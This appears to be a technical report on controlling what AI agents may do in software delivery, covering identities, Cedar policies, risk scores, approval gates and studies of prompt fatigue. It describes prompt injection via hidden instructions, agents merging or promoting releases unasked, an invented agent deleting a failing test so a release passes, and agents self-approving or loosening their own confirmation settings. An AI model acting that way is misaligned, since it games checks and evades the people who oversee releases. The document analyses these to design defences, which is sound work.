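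These memberships also take work to maintain. Some organisations block new members from their projects, so the service account cannot be added. The GitLab issue *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* reports that agent sessions in such projects opened, produced no logs and eventually failed. Failing is safer than letting the agent in, but the user gets no indication of what to fix.

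### The intersection rule

Harness (2026) describes how it also limits what its Worker Agents, which run as steps in a pipeline, can do during one run. For each run, Harness creates a token that covers only the permissions declared for that step, such as executing one pipeline. It refuses to create the token if the user lacks any of those permissions. On every later request, it checks the user's roles and then the token's scope, and it deletes the token when the run ends.

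GitLab's design combines the permissions of the user and the agent, while Harness's token combines those of the user and the session. A control plane can apply all three limits together:

**permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the session allows**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the control plane permits an action only if it is in all three sets. Suppose `release-agent` serves the teams that run the payments service and a ledger service. Maya is responsible for payments and a login service, and she opens a session that lets the agent read test results and promote releases to production.

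| Action | Maya may | `release-agent` may | Session allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staging results for payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Promote payments to production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Promote ledger to production | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Promote login to production | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Roll back payments in production | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
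| Delete the production environment | Yes | No | No | Refused |

A platform that checked only Maya's permissions would allow five of these six actions. One that checked only the agent's permissions would allow four, including the ledger release that Maya isn't allowed to make. The combined rule allows two. If Leo opened the same session and could read the payments results but not promote any of the three services, the combined rule would allow only the first action.

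Narrow access can delay a rollback. If 2.4.1 fails in production, the agent cannot restore 2.4.0 until Maya opens a session that includes rollbacks, so she may have to do it herself. The rule also depends on somebody choosing sensible limits, since an agent account with an admin role adds almost no restriction beyond the user's own permissions.

The intersection also does not establish that Maya wanted a particular action. GitLab warns that agents can process untrusted input, such as an issue comment or a file that an attacker controls. Instructions hidden in that input could lead Maya's agent to promote a version she never mentioned, because promotion is in all three sets. They could not make it delete the production environment through the control plane.

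### Cloudflare and Octopus Deploy disagree

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, decided against giving its employees' agents separate accounts. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that such accounts would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear which person is responsible. Cloudflare's internal MCP servers therefore identify the employee through OAuth, and the agent works with that employee's permissions.

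The drawback is that other systems attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Roe-Meschke and Johnson illustrate this with an invented engineer, Joe, whose account closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Joe has several agents running in three sessions, and it takes half an hour to find the faulty one. Cleaning up is even harder, because Joe has also been closing tickets by hand and the ticketing system records every change under his name.

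Cloudflare responded with WriteGuard, a layer that checks and logs tool calls on its MCP servers. It records which client and session made each change and, where the receiving application supports it, adds a visible label to the text the agent writes. For example, a comment on a merge request shows that an agent wrote it on Joe's behalf. The label needs a text field, which a deployment may not have.

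Octopus Deploy advises giving agents their own accounts. Readers of the audit log can then recognize agent activity without added labels, but an entry under a shared `release-agent` account does not identify Maya. Octopus Deploy also offers an option closer to Cloudflare's approach. Users can mark an API key as an agent key when they create it on their own account, and Octopus Deploy then tags the key throughout the product. Maya could use such a key to keep her agent's activity visible without creating a separate account.

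Neither company publishes figures on how its approach performs. Cloudflare's experience also provides little evidence about releases, because the company blocks agents from merging code, a step that typically starts a deployment there. Cloudflare's objection to a second set of permissions is still serious, and it also applies to GitLab, where administrators have to manage the service account's memberships.

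The better choice depends mainly on who uses the agent. When several people share an agent, checking each user's permissions matters most, because a shared account lets Leo do things only Maya should be allowed to do. An agent that runs on a schedule has no user permissions to check, so a separate account with narrow permissions works better. For a shared agent, checking both the user's and the agent's permissions is best if the platform supports it, because this restricts the agent without giving Leo extra access.

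### Withdrawing access

Suppose Maya moves to another team and loses the right to release payments. If the agent acts as Maya, it loses that right too. If it uses only the `release-agent` account, its permissions stay the same, and Maya can keep releasing payments through it until an administrator separately withdraws her access to the agent. A platform that checks both identities will refuse her release requests once it applies her new role.

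When an agent malfunctions, an administrator needs to stop it without cutting off Maya's access. If the agent has its own account, the administrator can disable its key, although this also stops the agent for everyone else who uses it. If the agent acts as Maya, the administrator needs a way to end its session without disabling her account. Otherwise, Maya could lose access during an incident, just when she needs to roll back the release by hand.

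Token exchange can delay the withdrawal of an agent's authority. Jones and colleagues note that cancelling the original token does not generally cancel a token issued in exchange for it. A service that relies only on the contents of the new token may accept it until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the delay. A token in one of the standard's examples lasts a minute. Harness's tokens for pipeline agents usually last minutes and never more than a day. Harness also checks the user's roles on each request, so a change to those roles can take effect before the token expires.

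### Attributing an action

If a payments service fails overnight after an agent deploys a change, an investigator needs to know which agent deployed it and who asked for it. If the log identifies only one of them, the investigator has to look for the other elsewhere, such as in the agent's session records, which the organisation may not have kept.

When a pipeline calls another system with shared credentials, that system's records can hide both the agent and the user behind the request. Harness gives the example of a pipeline that runs at 2 am and changes several tickets in Jira, a work-tracking tool. Jira attributes the changes to whoever set up the connection months earlier. Harness therefore keeps its own record of each outgoing call, including the agent, the run and the user who started the run.

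GitLab's developer guide, *Composite Identity*, says that since version 19.3 a single audit event has recorded both the service account and the user it acts "on behalf of". The guide warns against sharing one service account among several features, because the same account might then appear to have both written and reviewed a change.

Attribution also affects who may approve a change. When a flow opens a merge request for Maya, GitLab lists Maya as its author, even though the service account did the work. By default, GitLab does not let authors approve their own merge requests. If GitLab listed the service account instead, Maya could tell the agent what to write and then approve the result as if she were a second person. An organisation that gives its release agent a separate account needs a similar rule. Otherwise, Maya could request version 2.4.1 through `release-agent` and approve the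 release herself.

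## How does the control plane decide whether a request is permitted?

After the delivery control plane establishes that `release-agent` sent the request on Maya's behalf, it decides whether version 2.4.1 may go to production. It checks roles and evaluates written rules, then allows the request, denies it or requires approval.

### One decision from start to finish

The control plane first validates the token that identifies Maya and her agent. If the token is invalid, the control plane refuses the call without evaluating any rules.

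The control plane then works out exactly what the call refers to. Maya's agent sent the names payments, 2.4.1 and production, so the control plane looks up the digest behind 2.4.1 and finds the cluster that "production" stands for. Ambiguous names in a rule can make it apply to more tools than intended. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, its engine identifies a tool by name alone, so a rule that forbids `execute_query` blocks every tool of that name unless the rule also specifies a server. This ambiguity is more dangerous in a rule that permits something, because it could let the agent call a `promote_release` tool on a server that nobody has reviewed.

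The rules also depend on facts about the release, such as its test results and whether the company currently allows production changes. The control plane has to fetch these facts itself, because if it accepted a `tests_passed` argument from the call, the model could fill in the answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that a decision based on attributes may rest on ones "produced by the very model it governs". Other facts are unavailable to any rule, such as a user's location when an agent acts for them on Redpanda's platform, because the request arrives from the platform's own network address.

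The control plane checks roles next. Maya's role allows her to promote payments to production, so her request continues, while Leo's stops at this check. The policy engine then evaluates the remaining rules against the facts.

Several delivery and automation products already work this way for all deployments, whoever starts them. Before each deployment runs, Octopus Deploy checks a structured description of it against rules written in Rego, and blocks or flags the deployment if it breaks a rule. Ansible Automation Platform queries a separate engine, Open Policy Agent, and stops the action if the engine finds a violation, as Red Hat's *Implement policy enforcement* explains. Some rules check the deployment process instead of the release. For example, an Octopus rule can require every production deployment to include an approval step.

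### A policy for the payments service

The policy below is written in Cedar for an imagined control plane. A production release needs passing tests, a known digest and an open change window, which is a period when the company allows changes to production.

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"payments-releasers",
  action == Action::"promote",
  resource == Environment::"payments-production"
);

forbid (
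  principal,
  action == Action::"promote",
  resource == Environment::"payments-production"
) unless {
  context has digest &&
  context has tests &&
  context.tests.result == "passed" &&
  context.tests.digest == context.digest &&
  context has change_window &&
  context.change_window == "open"
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` statement matches, so the policy doesn't need a line for default deny. The `permit` statement covers members of the group that may release payments, which includes Maya. The `forbid` statement blocks everyone, including Maya, unless all the conditions hold. The `context` holds the facts the control plane has gathered, and each `has` test checks that a fact is present before the rule uses it.

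Suppose Maya's agent requests the promotion on Monday and the control plane allows it, but the rollout fails for an unrelated reason. Overnight, someone rebuilds the package and moves the tag 2.4.1 to the new build. On Tuesday the agent sends an identical call. The digests here are invented and shortened.

| Fact | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Digest behind 2.4.1 | `8f3a` | `c41d` |
| Test result in staging | Passed | Passed |
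| Digest that the tests ran on | `8f3a` | `8f3a` |
| Change window | Open | Open |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

On Monday every condition holds, so the `forbid` does not apply and the `permit` allows the release. On Tuesday the passing tests belong to a different package, so the `forbid` applies and overrides Maya's permission. A rule that compared only version numbers would have allowed an untested build to be released.

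The conditions are in the `forbid` so that they apply to every release, whatever other permissions exist. If they were in the first `permit` instead, and an administrator later added a broad `permit` for the operations team, that team could release untested versions.

The policy may also be too strict for rollbacks. Kargo rolls back by promoting an earlier version again. If the control plane treats that as an ordinary promotion, the policy will block the team from restoring 2.4.0 outside the change window. The team therefore needs a separate rollback action with a looser rule.

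Cedar itself returns only allow or deny. Docker's gateway adds a third outcome, in which the request waits for someone to confirm it. An administrator sets this by writing the annotation `@requireApproval` above a `permit` statement, and it applies to requests that match that statement.

### When rules conflict, fail or arrive late

Under Docker's *MCP policy reference*, a matching `forbid` overrides everything else, and an approval requirement overrides a plain `permit`. The gateway therefore rejects a forbidden request without asking anyone to approve it, and a broad `permit` added later can't remove an approval step. Docker's engine recognises an approval requirement only by the exact name `@requireApproval`, so a `permit` labelled `@requireConfirmation` allows the request immediately.

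A `permit` or `forbid` that depends on a missing argument does not match. Default deny then blocks the request in the case of a `permit`, but an unmatched `forbid` blocks nothing. For example, if a team permits all promotions and forbids those whose `to` argument is "production", a call whose arguments the gateway cannot read would pass the policy check, although the tool might still reject it. The payments policy avoids this problem by putting its tests after `unless`, so a missing fact leaves the `forbid` in force.

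Redpanda's engine denies a request when a `forbid` rule produces an error. This is safe but can block far more than the rule's author intended. For example, a `forbid` rule that reads a tag without first checking that the tag exists would produce an error for every untagged resource, so the engine would deny access to all of them. Redpanda rejects rules with this mistake when someone tries to save them.

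Rules that depend on labels can also fail when an update removes the label. Redpanda evaluates its rules against the state that an update would produce, so a rule that protects agents with a production tag does not block an update that removes the tag. After that update, the rule no longer protects the agent. To prevent this, administrators can write a second rule using a separate attribute, provided by Redpanda, that lists the tags an update changes. A delivery control plane could have the same gap if an agent could relabel an environment.

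The policy engine can also be unavailable. A platform that fails closed then blocks any request it cannot check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. It recommends backup capacity for the engine and blocking the action if a check times out. Failing closed also stops an agent from rolling back a bad release while the engine is down, so people on call need another way to restore the service. It has no effect where enforcement is switched off. Docker's gateway denies by default only for users with active policy enforcement and permits all MCP activity for everyone else.

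A correct rule may also take effect late. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, changes take up to five minutes to reach developers' machines. Changes to file-access rules can take longer to apply, because the product checks those rules only when it creates a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent. A running sandbox keeps its old access until someone removes that sandbox.

If Maya's company started a change freeze at 5 pm by editing a policy, and the edit took a similar time to take effect, a release at 5:03 might still go through. The payments policy reduces this risk by having the control plane look up the change window for each request, so the company can start a freeze by changing the calendar entry without editing the policy. This works only if the control plane reads the current entry and not a stored copy.

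### Risk tiers, read-only modes and tool subsets

Simpler controls switch whole tools on or off without examining the particular release. Cloudflare's WriteGuard assigns each tool on its MCP servers to one of four risk tiers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson give these examples:

| Risk tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read Only | View the status of a pipeline; read a merge request |
| Minimal Impact | Add a reaction; mark a notification as read |
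| Contained Write | Add a comment; create a merge request |
| Critical | Merge code; trigger a production deployment; delete records in bulk |

The tier helps determine whether WriteGuard logs a call and whether it permits the call. Each tool also has its own on/off setting. Cloudflare switches off the merge tool to enforce the ban on agent merges described earlier. A deployment usually follows a merge, so a person starts the deployment too. In one example from Roe-Meschke and Johnson, an engineer asks an agent for help reviewing a change, and the agent tries to merge it without being asked. WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

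This control is easy to understand and hard for an agent to get around by arguing, but it is coarse. Cloudflare's example configuration gives each tool a single tier, so a tool such as `promote_release` would be Critical for staging as well as production. A team could split it into separate tools for staging and production, but neither would check whether release 2.4.1 had passed its tests. WriteGuard is in private beta outside Cloudflare.

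The tier also has to come from a reliable source. Cloudflare's engineers classify the tools themselves. Docker's policies can use a `readOnly` label that the MCP server supplies, but Docker calls such labels advisory because a server may mislabel its tools. If the label is missing, Docker assumes the tool can make changes.

On CloudBees's Unify MCP server, the agent's client chooses which sets of tools it receives and whether its access is read-only. By default, it receives a set of read-only tools. It can request additional sets, such as one for workflows or one for policies. These include both read-only tools and tools that make changes, unless the client adds a setting that removes all the tools that make changes.

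Tool subsets also take up less of the model's context than the full list, and CloudBees recommends enabling no more than two sets at a time. Like the read-only setting on Akuity's open-source server, they offer little protection if the agent can edit its client's configuration, so the role check on each call is still the reliable limit. Tools are grouped by product function, not by risk. The workflow set contains one tool that starts a run and another that approves a run waiting at a manual gate, so an agent that needs the first may receive both.

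### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Suppose 2.4.1 fails a test in staging. Maya's role lets her edit the test workflow, start a run and promote a release, and her agent has the same permissions. The agent could take these steps:

1. It edits the workflow to remove the failing test.
2. It runs the workflow again, and the remaining tests pass.
3. It asks the control plane to promote the version that has just passed.

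A role check permits each step. The payments policy also allows the promotion, because it finds a passing result for the correct digest. The agent has changed what "passed" means without lying about any fact, and the rule that examines the promotion receives no information about the earlier edit. This example is invented, but an agent could carry out the first two steps with CloudBees' tools for editing and starting workflows. CloudBees also offers tools that edit policies, so an agent with broad enough permissions could loosen a rule, make a release and then restore the rule.

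Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations worry about have this structure. Their basic example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action may be acceptable on its own, but together they may leak data.

They propose that each rule give the agent's next step a score from 0 to 1, which represents the probability that the step breaks the rule. For rule j, the score is:

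**pⱼ = πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ)**

A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, and s is the step it wants to take. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about other agents. The function πⱼ is the rule, and it must return the same score for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

In this model, ordinary access control is a rule that ignores the path. It returns 0 if the agent may perform that type of action and 1 if it may not. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a rule, because it may make a bad step less likely but cannot stop one.

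A rule for the payments example could return 1 if the agent proposes a production promotion after editing the test workflow, unless somebody has since reviewed the edit. Otherwise, it would return 0. If a different agent made the edit, the rule would also need the shared record.

An existing policy language can handle this. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most practical rules can work from a few stored values, such as whether an approval has occurred, without rereading the whole path. The control plane could store a `tests_edited` value for each release and add it to the `context` in the Cedar policy. Detecting the edit is harder. If the agent changes the workflow by pushing a commit directly to Git, a delivery control plane that receives only promotion requests will not detect the change unless it checks the repository.

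The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine based on this design. Kyvvu's shared record can lag when many agents act at once, so the engine may miss a violation that depends on another agent's very recent step.

### Combining the scores

Several rules may score the same step. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into one value, v, the probability that the step breaks at least one rule:

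**v = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)**

The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. Each 1 − pⱼ is the probability that the step complies with one rule. Their product is the probability that it complies with all of them, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one violation.

Suppose three rules score Maya's promotion at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05:

**v = 1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.684 = 0.316**

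The organisation decides by comparing v with thresholds it sets. For example, it might allow a step if v is below 0.25, require approval from 0.25 to 0.60 and block anything higher. The promotion would then need approval, even though no single rule scored it above 0.20.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the possible violations are independent, meaning that breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. Rules about releases often fail this test. Suppose one rule gives 0.20 because the release changes the database, and another gives 0.20 because the release is hard to reverse. If it is hard to reverse only because it changes the database, both rules are measuring one risk. The formula gives:

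**v = 1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.36**

The actual probability is still 0.20, but the duplicated rule has moved the release from automatic approval to human review.

For the earlier three scores, the probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.20, if the smaller risks occur only together with the largest one, to 0.35, if no two violations ever occur together. The formula's 0.316 is within that range, but choosing it requires evidence about how the risks are related. Where two rules clearly measure the same thing, a team could merge them or use only the higher score.

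The combined value v can also rise with the number of rules. Ten independent rules that each score 0.05 give a value of about 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues initially write that v does not grow artificially with the number of rules, but later list this effect as an open problem, because many low scores could block an action that no individual rule would block. They recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records the results, so the team can see how the rules interact before enforcing them.

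These problems don't arise when every rule returns only 0 or 1. In that case v is 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the same result as a `forbid` that overrides every `permit`. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most rules that organisations need are of this simple kind.

Graduated scores also need to be calibrated, so that about 20 of every 100 steps scored 0.20 turn out to be violations. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and have not been calibrated against actual violations. A combined score of 0.316 from uncalibrated rules therefore does not mean a 32% chance of harm. Surapani and colleagues would use risk scores only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs more scrutiny, and would keep fixed rules for anything that must never happen. That is safer for releases, because a good score on other measures should not compensate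 for an unknown digest.

### Permission to call an API and authority for a task

Suppose Maya asks her agent whether 2.4.1 passed its tests. The agent finds that it did and, trying to be helpful, promotes the version to production. The payments policy allows this because Maya is allowed to release payments, the tests passed and the change window is open. The policy doesn't check whether Maya asked for the promotion, and she had only asked about the tests.

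Surapani and colleagues describe this as the gap between an agent's permission to call an API and its authority to make a specific call for a specific task on a user's behalf. They find that cloud providers' permission systems cover API permissions but do not represent the task. The session limits in the previous section narrow the gap, but a session that allows promotions still doesn't specify which version Maya wants or how many times the agent may act.

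One remedy is what they call an authorization envelope, a structured record of the operations, resources and time that a task allows. When Maya asks for the release, the control plane could create a record for one promotion of digest `8f3a` to production. The policy would then need three more conditions after `unless`:

```
  && context has task
  && context.task.digest == context.digest
  && context.task.promotions_left > 0
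```

If Maya only asks about test results, no such record exists, so the engine denies the promotion. If she asks for the release, the agent can carry out the promotion once, and the control plane closes the record when the promotion finishes.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar denial in a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains hidden instructions to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary, but its task allows it only to read the calendar, so the enforcement point denies the request. This is a worked example, not an experiment, but it shows why a narrow task record can stop an action even if the policy engine does not detect the attack that caused it.

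Surapani and colleagues also propose seven requirements for authorising agents and rate how well existing mechanisms meet them. The second column of the table below gives their ratings for role, attribute and policy rules as a group. The third column shows how each requirement applies to a delivery control plane.

| Requirement | Rating for role and policy rules | What the control plane would need to add |
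|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a person | None | Verified identities for the person and the agent |
| State explicitly what the person delegated | Partial | A task record |
| Narrow authority at each handover | None | Tokens that a later service can restrict but not widen |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining sources | None | A mechanism that the review did not find |
| End authority when the task ends | None | A task record that closes or expires |
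| Check every call independently | Substantial | Removal of routes that avoid the check |
| Keep a tamper-resistant record | None | A protected audit log |

Two members of the team assigned the ratings, which describe the literature they reviewed, not the performance of products in use. Because each mechanism is rated separately, the ratings understate what policy engines can do in a complete system. An engine cannot verify Maya's identity or keep a record of whether her task has ended, but it can enforce rules about both if another component supplies the facts.

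The enforcement point's position determines which facts it can obtain. Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has less information about the task. A delivery control plane is close to the resource, so it can reliably refuse a promotion, but it can't use anything from Maya's conversation with her agent unless another program passes on the relevant part.

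The remaining difficulty is turning Maya's words into a task record. "Promote 2.4.1 to production" is easy to translate, but "get the payments fix out today" could refer to several versions and might or might not include a database change. If a model writes the record, it may misinterpret her request, or hidden instructions may lead it to request more authority than she intended. A policy engine can check exactly whether the agent's call matches the record, but not whether the record matches what Maya meant, so she would have to check that herself before the control plane accepts the record.

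## When must a person approve, and what makes the approval count?

Suppose the organisation's rules require a person's approval before Maya's agent can promote version 2.4.1. The agent's client can show Maya a confirmation dialog, or the delivery platform can hold the release at an approval gate until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The gate stops the release even if the agent uses a client that doesn't show a dialog.

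### How a dialog and a gate work

MCP servers ask users questions through a feature called elicitation. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), Maya's release would go like this:

1. The client sends the `promote_release` call.
2. The server replies with a question, such as "Promote payments 2.4.1 to production?"
3. The client shows Maya the question and identifies the server that asked it.
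4. The client repeats the call with her answer, which is accept, decline, or cancel if she closed the dialog without choosing.
5. If the answer is accept, the server starts the promotion.

The server has no direct contact with Maya. It receives the word "accept" from the client, and a client that accepts everything automatically would send the same word.

Elicitation also has a URL mode, in which the client opens a web page where Maya interacts with the server. Here "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, and the server checks its own records to see whether she finished. In the specification, this mode is meant for sensitive steps such as entering an API key, but a control plane could also use it for an approval page that requires Maya to sign in.

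An approval gate sits in the pipeline or in a gateway in front of the tools. AWS's *Approve or reject an approval action in CodePipeline* describes a pipeline that stops at the approval step and fails if an approver rejects it or nobody answers within seven days. *Require human approval for agent tool calls* describes how Permit.io's gateway holds an individual tool call in the same way. A gate can wait much longer than a dialog. Cloudflare's documentation lists typical waits of minutes for elicitation and months or years for an approval step in a durable workflow.

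### Harness's rules and Maya's release

Harness's MCP server has four tools that make changes: create, update, delete and execute. All four prompt for confirmation through elicitation. Promoting 2.4.1 involves running a pipeline, so it uses the execute tool.

According to the detailed rules in Harness' *Approvals and safety*, if the client does not support elicitation, the server blocks delete calls but lets create, update and execute calls proceed without a confirmation dialog. This contradicts the page's opening claim that the server stops an operation when it cannot get confirmation. Harness lists Cursor and VS Code as supporting elicitation, and Claude Desktop and Windsurf as not yet supporting it.

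For agents that work unattended, Harness also lets whoever runs the server turn off dialogs up to a chosen level of risk. The thresholds run from `none`, which keeps every dialog, through `low_write`, `medium_write` and `high_write` to `all`, which turns every dialog off.

| Threshold | Maya's client | Promotion to production | Deletion of an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Cursor | Waits for Maya's answer | Waits for Maya's answer |
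| `none` | Claude Desktop | Starts without a dialog | The server blocks it |
| `all` | Either | Starts without a dialog | Proceeds without a dialog |

In Claude Desktop, the release therefore starts without confirmation even at the strictest threshold. Blocking only delete calls can also let deletions through, because running a pipeline counts as an execute call even if one of its steps deletes something.

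A session can set a stricter threshold than the server's but not a looser one. If the platform team sets the server to `low_write`, Maya can require approval for every change in her session, but her agent cannot raise the session's threshold to `all`. This limit works on a shared server that the platform team controls. If the server runs on Maya's laptop, its threshold is an environment variable, and Harness's setup examples put such variables in the client's configuration file. An agent that can edit that file could loosen the threshold, as with the read-only setting on Akuity's open-source server.

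An approval step in the pipeline avoids these problems. Harness's *Gets Approval Instances by Execution Id* shows that each approval belongs to one pipeline run and lists user groups. Maya's agent could start the run from any client, and the run would wait at the approval step.

Octopus Deploy also has both kinds of check. Its MCP server asks for confirmation before every write or delete, but Kapelonis notes that a setting turns the prompt off for unattended use. In his example, releases still need a separate manual approval before they go to production.

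### Why Cloudflare does not rely on dialogs

Cloudflare decided it could not rely on elicitation prompts to control its employees' agents because, according to Roe-Meschke and Johnson, the prompts behave differently across clients and users can turn them off. Cloudflare therefore enforces its ban on agent merges on the server.

Many users do turn prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions in its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or set the client to run shell commands without prompting. These prompts come from the client, not an MCP server, but the figures show how readily people remove interruptions when they can.

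Dialogs still have advantages. Maya can answer one in seconds, while a colleague may take hours to get to an approval queue. She also knows what she asked for. If she wanted only the test results and sees a dialog to confirm a production release, she can tell that the agent has gone too far. Her colleague would see a well-formed request for a tested version and might approve it. A dialog is therefore a useful check on whether the agent understood Maya, but it cannot replace a gate that controls whether the release may go ahead.

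### What an approval has to cover

Suppose Nadia, an invented second engineer on the payments team, has to approve production changes. Her approval should cover one specific action, and the platform should be able to check each of these details:

| Detail in the approval | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The exact content, identified by its digest | The platform releases a different package with the same version number |
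| The target | An approval meant for staging permits a production release |
| The operation | An approval to release a version also permits a deletion |
| The approver | Nobody can check that Nadia had the right to approve |
| The expiry time | The agent uses the approval next week, when conditions have changed |

The content of an approval matters most when the plan changes afterwards. Terraform can produce a plan that lists its changes before it makes them. Suppose Maya's agent prepares a plan that adds a second copy of the payments database, and Nadia approves it at 2 pm. The agent then corrects a setting and generates a new plan, which deletes the main database and creates an empty one. If Nadia's approval refers only to "the payments database change", it appears to cover the new plan. If it contains the digest of the plan she read, the control plane can detect the difference and prompt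 her for a new approval.

An MCP server has a similar problem with dialogs, because the question and the answer belong to separate requests. The server can give the client a block of encoded data to return with the answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers to assume that an attacker may control this data. If the data affects authorization, the server must be able to detect tampering. The data should also identify the user, expire quickly and include a digest of the important parameters.

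These precautions do not stop someone from using the same approval twice. If Maya rolls back 2.4.1 because it is faulty, a client could release it again by repeating the accepted call before that call expires. The specification therefore requires the server itself to enforce single use when an approval must work only once.

Some approvals deliberately cover more than one request. TrueFoundry says its gateway can grant approval for a period of time, covering one requester, one server and one tool until it expires. If Nadia grants Maya an hour's use of `promote_release` so that her agent can promote version 2.4.1, the gateway would also let the agent promote 2.4.2 during that hour without further approval from Nadia.

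Automated reviewers can also apply consent too broadly. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a separate model call that checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

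### A signed token that works once

Bazar's *ocm-mcp-server*, a small open-source project, puts most of these details into a signed token. It lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters through a central hub. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal with the complete configuration and a short summary. The server checks the proposal against its rules and the hub's policies but applies nothing.
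2. A person reviews the proposal and runs `ocm-mcp approve` on a trusted terminal. The command creates a token and signs it with a private key.
3. The person gives the token to the agent.
4. The agent asks the server to apply the proposal and includes the token.
5. The server verifies the signature with the matching public key and applies the change.

The token contains the operation, the issuer, the intended server, a hash of the approved content and an expiry time. By default it expires after an hour, and it works only once. The agent can carry the token but cannot alter it or use it for a different change. A rollback needs its own proposal and token. The project's tests confirm that the server refuses expired tokens, reused tokens and, for a rollback, tokens issued for applying a change.

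The protection depends on where the private key is stored. By default, it is in the same directory as the server's other files, and Bazar recommends moving it to a separate account or device. If Maya's agent has a shell on a machine where it can read the key, it can run the approval command itself. The listed fields also do not include the approver, so the token proves that somebody with the key approved the change but not that Nadia did. A team that needs to know who approved a change would have to give each approver a separate key or record the name elsewhere.

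The token also cannot show that the approver understood the change. The agent writes the summary, so a person who reads only the summary is relying on the agent's account of its own work. The hash guarantees that the server applies the approved configuration, even if the summary left out the dangerous part.

### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, the person who requests a change cannot also approve it. The rule catches mistakes the requester overlooked and ensures that one stolen account is not enough to make a release. Red Hat's *Using manual approval in OpenShift Pipelines* shows how a pipeline can implement the rule with a list of named approvers and a minimum number of approvals. GitLab recommends applying the same sign-off rules to a proposed code change whether a developer or an agent opened it.

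An agent that acts as Maya can break this rule without stealing anything. Harness' *run-pipeline* gives agents instructions for both starting a pipeline and approving one that is waiting. Under OAuth, the agent's calls carry Maya's identity. If Maya belongs to the group that may approve payments releases, her agent could start a release and then approve it in her name. The log would contain a valid approval from an authorised person, even though no person had looked at the release.

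To prevent this, the platform can refuse approvals from whoever started the run. The rule must compare people, not just accounts, or Maya could get around it by using `release-agent`. It also doesn't help if Nadia has an agent that approves requests for her, because two people's identities would appear in the log even though neither person had made a decision.

The approval should therefore require something that agents do not have, such as a fresh sign-in on a separate device. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, warns against requesting this sign-in through the agent's client. Few clients can handle a new sign-in request mid-session. The rest pass it to the model as an ordinary error, and the model tries something else. WorkOS recommends pausing the call while the person approves it outside the agent's channel.

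OpenShift Pipelines currently accepts only human users as approvers. Red Hat's *Accept service accounts as approvers*, an open feature request, would let automated systems use service accounts to approve or reject a waiting run. This would be useful for a security scanner, but it would also let any agent with access to such an account approve a run. The current restriction applies to the type of account, so it would not stop an agent that uses Nadia's credentials.

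### What repeated prompts do to attention

Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that human approval reduces risk but fails when overly trusting users accept destructive actions without checking them. The best available measurements of how often this happens are two approval rates Anthropic has published for Claude Code. Its article on building auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company reported 97%.

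If 97% of the requested commands are safe, a careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence about danger.

Anthropic's controlled study is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

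Anthropic reports that the testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so both checks together would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than Maya would have with a production service. Anthropic does not report whether the point at which each tester saw the dangerous command was random. If it was not, part of the decline could reflect differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that correcting for moderate flaws in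 the study would not make these prompts a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

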